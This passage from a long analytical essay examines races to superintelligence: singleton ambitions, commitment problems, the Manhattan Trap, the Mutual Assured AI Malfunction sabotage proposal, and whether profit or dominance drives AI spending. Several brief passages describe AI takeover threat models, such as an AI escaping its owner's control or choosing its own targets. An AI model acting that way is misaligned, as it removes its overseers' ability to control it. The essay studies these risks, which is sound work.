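Even with its competitors gone, the winning group could be short of time. Its members would have to decide what to do with the most powerful technology in the world, and each faction would have reason to settle the question before another did. Soares hopes that once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, humanity will be able to take its time over such decisions. That would require a group with the power of a singleton to hold off everyone else for years without using that power for itself, and then to give it up.

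## How states respond to a rival's bid for dominance

A government that feared a pivotal act could attack the project behind it while the AI was still in development, and would have even more reason to do so if the project belonged to a rival state.

### Why a promise of restraint would not help

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. If the United States builds more data centres to avoid falling behind China, China cannot be sure their purpose is defensive. It may build more of its own, or prepare to disable the American ones.

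A state that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can hope to catch up, but not if its rival is about to gain total superiority. No promise from the rival can reassure it, because nothing would make the rival keep its word afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains how it can start a war even when both sides would prefer a bargain.

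Suppose two states equally share resources worth 100. One is about to build a superintelligence, which would let it leave the other with only 10. If the laggard attacks before then, each side has an even chance of winning everything, and the war costs each side 20, so each can expect 30. The frontrunner would rather promise the laggard 40 and keep 60 than fight. But once it had the superintelligence, it could break that promise and leave the laggard with 10. The laggard therefore attacks, because it expects 30 from war and only 10 from peace.

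If the laggard thinks the frontrunner might fail, it compares the 30 it expects from war with an average of 10 if the frontrunner succeeds and 50 if it fails, weighted by the likelihood of each. It attacks only if it thinks the frontrunner is more than 50 percent likely to succeed. Nuclear weapons make attack less attractive by making war more destructive. If war reduced each side's payoff by 45, the laggard would expect only 5 from fighting and would accept subordination at 10. But if it valued life under a rival's singleton at −50 instead of 10, it would attack if it thought the frontrunner was more than 45 percent likely to succeed.

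Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Even a sincere American government could not bind its successors.

*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) presents a similar problem to military readers. Zweibelson, who directed a strategy group at US Space Command, uses "singleton" for an AI that takes over central decision-making for an organisation or a whole society. He writes that it might free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic war between those who have a singleton and those trying to build one. By Bostrom's definition, a state with a singleton could stop other projects with little fighting. The more dangerous time comes earlier, when the frontrunner's AI is strong enough to frighten rivals but can't yet hold them off.

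### The Manhattan Trap

In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, the race is too dangerous to be worth running.

War is the earliest danger. If a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, every nuclear power would have reason to stop a rival from completing one. An attacker would have to act before the system was ready, and might hope that a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons would not bring full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing state might avoid such an attack, and find a problem with each.

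- Its rivals might not realise what is at stake. But then they are not racing for superintelligence, so there is no need to beat them to it.
- It might hide the project. But data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expect to win. But then the race is so close that nobody can afford to slow down for safety.

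Tight security doesn't remove the danger either. It may stop rivals from stealing the technology and ending the frontrunner's lead, but rivals who cannot steal it have more reason to attack. Concentrating the work at a few well-guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, since an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. The sudden leap in ability that would bring such a military advantage would also make the AI harder to control, and competition would already have drawn effort away from safety.

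The last danger is that a state that wins the race to protect democracy from a Chinese superintelligence might end democracy at home. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of the AI would have the same superiority over their own country as over foreign ones. That would make a coup much easier and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people. If the work were done quickly and in secret, the public would have no chance to set limits beforehand.

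A racing state would have to escape all three dangers to win anything worth having. If it had an 80 percent chance of escaping each, its chance of escaping all three would be about 51 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state should prefer mutual restraint to victory, and this preference creates the trust dilemma described at the beginning.

Rendall and colleagues' argument works best against people who hold both assumptions, such as Aschenbrenner. They note that his plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war (a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger). The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

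The argument is weaker for a state that wants to dominate. If its rivals thought superintelligence was science fiction, such a state could race without provoking them, and having no competitors would give it no reason to stop. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states seek security rather than supremacy.

### Whether governments want what their citizens want

Even a government concerned with its state's survival may risk human extinction to avoid a more likely defeat by a rival, as Katzke and Futerman's example at the beginning showed. They contrast this with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere.

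The case for restraint can be weaker for leaders than for citizens. War and loss of control would harm both groups. Concentrated power would harm most citizens but could benefit the people who held it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to everyone, while racing alone carries a 40 percent risk of a disaster worth 0 and otherwise wins sole power. Racing would then have the higher expected value for any leader who values sole power at more than about 17.

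| | Value of victory | Average value of racing alone | Value of mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens who would lose their democracy | 3 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Leaders who would control the AI | 20 | 12 | 10 |

If the rival held back, the citizens would too, but their leaders would race. If both groups would also race against a racing rival, the contest is a trust dilemma for the citizens and a prisoner's dilemma for their leaders. Proof that the rival was holding back would not restrain these leaders, but a risk of disaster above 50 percent would.

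In defensive realism, the theory of international relations that Katzke and Futerman use, states put their survival first. A state can survive the end of its democracy, so the theory does not explain why a government should count losing democracy as a loss. Elections, courts and legislatures may give the government a reason to, but a secret emergency project would weaken their influence.

Leaders might still hold back because they could not be sure of ending up in charge. A president might lose power to the company that built the AI, and a dictator might lose it to the general who ran the project. Fearon similarly argues in the Perry World House volume that racing to get an AI with almost unlimited powers would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with it. The inference from "citizens prefer restraint" to "states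 prefer restraint" is therefore safest when leaders answer to the public or fear being replaced.

### Threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance

Governments that cannot rely on each other's restraint could try to enforce it by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

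The sabotage would become more severe if the other side carried on. A state might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend that states discuss where the limits lie, develop ways to verify what data centres are doing, and build the centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

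Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such threats are practical because AI projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they produce so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable companies and places. Protecting all this would take time and money that a developer needs for the race.

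*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotaging a rival's project: Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and neither Germany nor Iran could have answered with a nuclear strike. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage a dangerous project, but are weaker evidence that sabotage would stop an AI project in China or the United States.

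Whether the threat of sabotage deters a bid depends on the value of the prize. Suppose a project costs 10, superintelligence is worth 50, and a sabotaged state loses only its project. Sabotage must then be at least 80 percent likely to succeed to make the attempt not worthwhile. If superintelligence is worth 1,000, that figure rises to 99 percent. The threat is therefore least reliable when a state believes that the winner will rule the world.

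Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a version of this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, which would have to slow down to protect itself and would reveal its intentions by ignoring each warning. Further punishment would also help. In the example with a prize of 50, if a sabotaged state lost another 40, sabotage would need only a 44 percent chance of success. But that punishment could start the war the arrangement is meant to prevent.

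### What a rival can see

A threat to stop a bid for superintelligence works only if states can detect the bid. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they often could not.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly cost far less than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Research also takes place in many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than an intelligence service could report it. A state that spies to find out how far its rival has progressed may also steal the rival's methods, which would speed up its own project and alarm the rival further.

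Arnold distinguishes two errors a state might make. It might miss a rival's breakthrough until the rival is already dominant, or it might mistake a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service, for a bid for dominance and attack it. Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and an intelligence service detects 90 percent of such cases but also raises the alarm in 10 percent of harmless ones. Only about 32 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

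These errors can make each other worse. If one state thinks its rival is about to attack because of mistaken information, it has reason to attack first, and the rival knows this. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such uncertainty is dangerous but say it comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They are right that governments would spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway. But a declared policy of attacking rival projects could make false alarms more likely to lead to war, unless inspections and frequent communication made those alarms less common.

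### Where the threshold lies

States would also need to agree on what calls for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI does without human involvement. They think this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objects that the proposed limits are unclear and hard to monitor. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering work at AI companies. People could gradually withdraw from the rest, and the data centre would look no different from outside once the last researcher had stopped making decisions.

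Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them. This comparison helps less than it seems to, because everyone can tell when an attack has shut down a power grid, and a rival that avoids all such attacks is safe. A country that wants the economic benefits of AI cannot avoid all AI research, so it needs to know what AI research its rivals will tolerate.

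Miles Brundage's chapter in the Perry World House volume suggests a partial remedy in which states would first agree on safety and security standards, then threaten only those that broke them. That would distinguish enforcement from an attack on any competitor that seemed to be getting ahead, but it requires states to reach an agreement, which deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether states should make their projects harder to attack

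In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence worked during the Cold War because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side would instead threaten to strike first. Mazarr also doubts that either power could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

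Cyberattacks are the obvious alternative to missile strikes, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better computer security made covert sabotage impossible, states that relied on deterrence would have only missiles to threaten with.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and then make such attacks less useful. They could spread out their facilities, hide some, and keep spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar recommendation. A state confident that its AI industry could survive an attack would have less reason to strike first.

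Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. They think a well-protected data centre may signal that its owner intends to ignore every warning. This is another example of the security dilemma, because the same concrete and backup generators can protect either an ordinary AI industry or a bid for world domination.

Which advice is better depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly and in many steps, with no state suddenly gaining control. If so, protection gains time at little risk. But if the intelligence explosion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear is possible, a protected project might reach superintelligence before anyone could interfere. The frontrunner would then be so threatening because it could survive an attack.

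### War by miscalculation

States might go to war over AI even if neither is close to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might not know that an enemy's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. Both sides might then enter a confrontation expecting to win. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 55 from war, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. If they had the same information and agreed that the odds were even, each would expect only 30, and they could easily compromise.

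A crisis would give states less time to discover a mistake. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and cause great harm before people can intervene. He adds that the United States and the Soviet Union took years to develop the ideas, diplomatic contacts and safeguards that helped them avoid nuclear war, while the balance in AI might change within weeks.

There are also good reasons to expect restraint. As Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, many policymakers still think of superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hardly start a nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless computing. Karl Mueller, also in the Perry World House volume, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would then destroy something China hoped to benefit from.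 Fearon worries less about a carefully planned nuclear first strike than about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

A crisis could arise over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a war there more likely. They also cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over a much smaller shift in power than the creation of a singleton.

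### The atomic bomb as a test

The atomic bomb is the closest historical case, and it began with a mistaken belief about a rival. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon. The fear was reasonable, since two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in late 1938. But Germany was not close to having a bomb. In 1942 it decided against a full-scale effort to make one, and it never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Meanwhile, the Manhattan Project grew into an enormous industry, and Allied saboteurs tried to stop a German bomb by attacking the Norwegian plant that supplied German scientists with heavy water.

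In November 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project for this reason. The work continued, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, above all defeating Japan. An AI race that began out of fear of China might similarly continue after that fear had gone.

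Some American hawks wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, from 1945 to 1949, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the US Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week.

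Restraint was one reason the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, but its small arsenal was another. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in 1948. That was probably not enough to defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. The monopoly therefore did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

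The Soviet Union did not trust American restraint. Two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. He rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control. With the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project, Soviet scientists copied the American design and tested it in August 1949. An American intelligence report written three weeks later, without knowledge of the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman responded to the test by ordering work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union soon built too.

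This history supports the security dilemma better than the prediction of preventive war. Each side's weapons led the other to build more, but neither attacked. The United States also considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States have attacked the nuclear projects of weaker countries, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. So states seem to attack when they expect to do so without serious retaliation.

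The comparison with AI fails in several ways, and some of the differences make war less likely. In 1945 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to protect its new project, whereas the United States and China both have them now. AI is also useful in peacetime, so a state may prefer to buy or copy a rival's technology rather than destroy it.

Other differences make a race to superintelligence more dangerous than the nuclear race. The Soviet Union could survive four years of American nuclear monopoly because a few dozen bombs could not prevent it from building its own. A superintelligence that could find and disable every rival project might do so within days. Rivals might also have no warning, since a new AI might leave no evidence like the radioactive dust from the Soviet test, which an American aircraft picked up within a week. A superintelligence might also choose its own targets, which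 atomic bombs could not do.

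## How much singleton ambitions add to commercial and military motives

The nuclear race depended on governments because atomic bombs could not be sold to the public. AI companies have paying customers and would compete for them even if nobody had ever thought of a singleton. If profit and ordinary military rivalry would have produced nearly the same AI race, the ambition to build a singleton did little to cause it.

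### Five reasons to compete

Competitors may have several of these motives at once, but each would give way under different conditions.

| Motive | What the competitor hopes to get | What would make it slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Customers, and perhaps much of the income that now goes to workers | Revenue that falls short of costs |
| Ordinary military advantage | Better weapons, intelligence and cyber defences than its rivals | Limits that also bind its rivals |
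| Prestige | Recognition as the leading company or country | Losing the public's admiration |
| Wanting a singleton | Lasting control over the world | Evidence that nobody could win or keep such control |
| Fearing another's singleton | Safety from a rival's rule | Proof that no rival is close to one |

If nobody wanted or feared a singleton, the AI race would probably resemble earlier contests over computers and fighter aircraft. Companies would still build data centres and rush out products, and armies would still buy drones, but coming second would be bearable. A company could drop a project that lost money, and a government could let a rival stay a year ahead, as governments do with most weapons. With less to lose, rivals would also put in less effort, as in the contest model.

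Singleton ambitions are hard to tell apart from commercial motives, because someone who wanted a singleton would need money for chips and would therefore sell chatbots like everyone else. A company can also take AGI very seriously without wanting a singleton or fearing one, because a system that could do most office work would be worth an enormous amount even to a company that obeyed every law.

### Whether the money followed superintelligence or products

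Bostrom described the singleton in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014, but for years such ideas attracted little money. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in funding in 2015. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much about every ten and a half hours. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts their capital spending for the quarter at over $210 billion, 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024. Their planned spending for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Some of this money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

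Revenue grew over the same period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that the company's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's revenue grew even faster. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

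The timing suggests that most of the money followed products, but talk of superintelligence also spread after ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and a congressional commission called for an AGI project that November. ChatGPT made both large profits and superintelligence seem more plausible, so timing alone can't separate their effects. Fear of a rival's singleton also contributed to the founding of OpenAI, which then made the product that set off the commercial race. Google had invented much of the underlying technology, though, so somebody would probably have released a similar chatbot anyway, perhaps later.

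Investors behave as if they want a return. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October 2026, partly because of worries about AI spending. Four of the five biggest spenders had invested more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. If shareholders expected one of these companies to rule the world, they would hardly care about one quarter's cash flow.

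OpenAI may soon provide a better test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months and that its quarterly performance fell nearly 20 percent short of its projections. A company that wanted only profit would eventually respond by spending less on new models, while one racing for control of the world would cut almost everything else first.

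### Developers with no stated aim of dominance

Amazon expects to make capital investments of $220 billion in 2026, the most of any technology company. Quiroz-Gutierrez lists Alphabet next with up to $205 billion, followed by Microsoft with about $170 billion and Meta with up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, comes last with up to $88 billion, although Musk wrote privately that he dreaded a DeepMind victory. Amazon is a retail and cloud computing company that did not originate in a dispute over who should control AGI, so its spending shows that companies can invest on this scale without Musk's fears. The ranking does not show that Musk is less determined, because SpaceX has less money than the others.

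Developers that give their models away are a cleaner comparison because they aren't trying to keep exclusive control of them. Moonshot released Kimi openly and still stayed close behind the best closed models, so it did not need singleton ambitions to move that fast.

It is less clear that the leaders would have moved as fast without such concerns. Followers learn from the leaders, so their speed depends partly on how fast the leaders go. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set much of the pace, and all three had founders who thought AGI would transform the world. Those founders may have started building general systems years before an ordinary company would have seen a market for them. Amazon has more money than Anthropic or OpenAI but spends much of it on computers for other companies, including Anthropic.

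Military budgets directly account for little of the investment. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 request was less than 1 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested that year. The Pentagon also buys AI under other headings, and Palantir, which supplies software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the big data centres mainly serve civilian customers.

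### What profit leaves unexplained

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The $21 billion loss makes sense if investors consider the company's future. It is about 2 percent of the $1 trillion valuation OpenAI was targeting as it prepared to sell shares.

Anthropic's commitments are more extreme. Nolan reports that it has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its revenue doubled every year, however, it would bring in about $950 billion over the next three years. Revenue had grown twelvefold in the previous year, and even the slower recent rate of 47 percent a quarter would more than quadruple it in a year. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was only $567 million. Its investors may be badly wrong about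 future profits, but they could make that mistake without wanting a singleton.

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory without products, is harder to explain by commercial motives. Its investors may hope for an enormous eventual return, but its founders gave up the early revenue their reputations could have brought. Concern about safety explains that choice better than profit does. That concern might include fear of what careless rivals would build, but the founders did not say they were trying to stop anyone from ruling the world.

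AI companies also give high priority to automating AI research, partly for profit, because researchers are expensive and customers pay for coding tools. *Against racing to AGI* describes two other reasons. Some people hope that an intelligence explosion will bring a decisive strategic advantage. Others want automated researchers to make AI safe, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. But in 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that plan, and it reportedly broke a promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power, so safety does not convincingly explain why OpenAI went on automating research. The remaining motives are profit and the hope of a decisive strategic advantage, and a company with either motive would do much the same work.

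The profit motive seems enough to explain why AI companies keep secrets. They hide their training methods, but they would hide them from commercial competitors even if no company wanted to build a singleton. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear race. Anthropic has even published its costs and computing commitments in a filing for a share sale, though a company preparing to take over the world would have good reason to stay private.

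### What American officials mean by winning

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race needs a finish line. Countries compete for economic growth but none of them ever wins, so "there is no GDP race". Reaching AGI would end the competition only if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, so the commission's proposal makes most sense to someone who expects that advantage. The commission may not have wanted a singleton, though, since it may only have feared that a rival would build one.

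In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer attributes the policy partly to a similar belief, that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, and says this belief became more influential after ChatGPT. The restrictions cost American chip companies sales, so corporate profit explains them poorly. Ordinary military rivalry explains them better, because China could use the same chips to develop weapons.

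The Trump administration's language sounds more like a bid for a singleton, but its policies mostly don't resemble one. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing a race "to achieve global dominance in AI". David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI at the time, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In the plan, the administration proposed to remove regulations, speed up construction, encourage wide adoption of American technology and have the government buy more AI, especially for the Department of Defense. These measures make sense for a government that wants market share and a better-equipped army.

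Chip sales are better evidence than the slogans because they show what officials are willing to give up. A government that expected the first AGI to decide who ruled the world would not sell its main rival the hardware to build one. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that national security experts were angry when the administration decided to resume sales of some Nvidia chips to China. The administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently tried to win a race to AGI. A supporter of the sales could answer, roughly as Sacks does, that China would otherwise build its own chips. But that argument is about long-term dependence and would make little sense if AGI were a year or two away.

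American statements from 2026 fit several motives. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Influence over standards could bring both sales and political power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and his company would benefit from both. In September, Trump said that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". A leader might say this out of fear of a rival's singleton or concern for prestige.

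Foreign governments have to guess which meaning is intended. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference when the administration released its Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. American officials who are thinking about market share can therefore make others fear a singleton. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that fear leaves the frontrunner less room for precautions.

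### What China is trying to do

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then it has concentrated on getting businesses to use AI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which were most valuable once they had spread through the economy.

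Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent. They found no sign in 2025 of large investments in anything like the Manhattan Project. China has also supported open models, which its rivals can use. Transformer adds that a serious state-led AGI project of the kind people imagine in Silicon Valley would require the government to concentrate the country's computing power, and it has made no concerted effort to do so.

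Like American executives, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI. In autumn 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this announcement to argue against a moratorium on superintelligence. It warned that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States paused alone.

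Wu's announcement is evidence that a large Chinese company takes superintelligence seriously, but it is weak evidence about state policy. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has ordinary reasons to build data centres and advertise its ambitions. Alibaba's $53 billion is less than a quarter of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026 alone. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market launch, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

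China's restraint may be partly due to limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would not make sense for them to bet everything on scaling up computing power to reach AGI. If so, a larger supply of chips could change their plans. Any secret state project would be left out of the Five-Year Plans. Several prominent Chinese scientists also think an AI must be able to act in the physical world before it can become general. A Chinese effort to reach AGI might therefore look like a robotics programme, and foreign analysts counting data centres could miss it.

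### Whether China is a pretext

Researchers worried about the language of an AI race before governments had put much money into one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running it and of winning it. They argued that the talk alone could lead developers to neglect safety and could make it harder for rivals to discuss shared problems. In 2019, The Intercept asked, "How would we 'beat' China, exactly?" and complained that advocates of a technology race had never defined victory.

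Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim later traced how technology companies had used the idea, in *When the chips are down* (2026). Transformer's article, which draws on their work, gives these examples:

- In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".
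- In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan. It used the rivalry to support requests for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

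Companies also use competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first, while Nvidia wants looser controls and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia sells chips.

These examples show that some companies have used China as a pretext, but not that everyone who warns about China is insincere. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have exaggerated the danger to make money, or he may have invested according to his beliefs. Biden's officials had less to gain personally, and they persisted with chip controls that an important American industry disliked.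 Transformer traces some of their ideas to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

Scholars also disagree about who mainly drives the story. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was constructed almost entirely by "US-associated actors". In their review of research on the supposed "AI cold war", He and Heeks put more weight on officials and commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. The critics they cite say the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology companies and defence contractors. Both accounts may be right, because each group helps the other. For example, an executive who wants a contract may warn officials about Chinese AI, and the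 officials may then come to fear it sincerely.

China has become one of the main arguments against slowing down, although OpenAI's early emails show that it was not the original reason for the race between American laboratories. A false claim that China is racing could affect policy as much as a true one, and might then become self-fulfilling.

### How much of the race comes from singleton ambitions

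The evidence differs so much across parts of the race that a single answer would be misleading. In this table, "fear" means only the fear that a rival could gain lasting control, not the fear of losing customers or facing better weapons.

| Part of the race | Wanting a singleton | Fearing another's singleton | Stronger motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of laboratories | Some, in DeepMind's hope for a single project | Moderate for OpenAI, small for later laboratories | Distrust of Google, concern about safety, commercial opportunity |
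| Funding | Very small | Small | Profit |
| Pace | Small | Small to moderate among the leaders | Profit |
| Secrecy | Very small | Small | Protection of trade secrets |
| American policy | Small | Moderate under Biden, smaller under Trump | Military advantage, market share, prestige |
| Chinese policy | No public evidence | Small so far | Economic growth, technological independence |

The judgement about funding is the most secure, because when investors sell shares over disappointing cash flow, that is good evidence that they want profits. The judgement about pace is the least secure, because nobody knows how quickly AI would have advanced if the people who expected AGI to transform the world had chosen other careers. Estimates of how many people want a singleton may also be too low, because anyone who wanted one would have good reason not to say so.

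A motive that adds little to a race's speed can still make the race much harder to stop. Companies that want only profit could accept a common speed limit, since none of them would lose customers to a faster rival. A government that thought a rival might secretly break the limit and gain permanent control would have reason to refuse, even if that fear had prompted almost none of the spending on data centres.

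## The case for racing anyway: one dangerous race against endless competition

Defenders of racing point out that commercial and military competition would go on even if no one were trying to build a singleton. They argue that one competitor can't stop the race by leaving it, and that a less careful one may take its place. A competitor that stays and gets far enough ahead can slow down when the danger is greatest. If it wins, it might end a competition that would otherwise threaten the world for centuries.

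### Why leaving the race might not help

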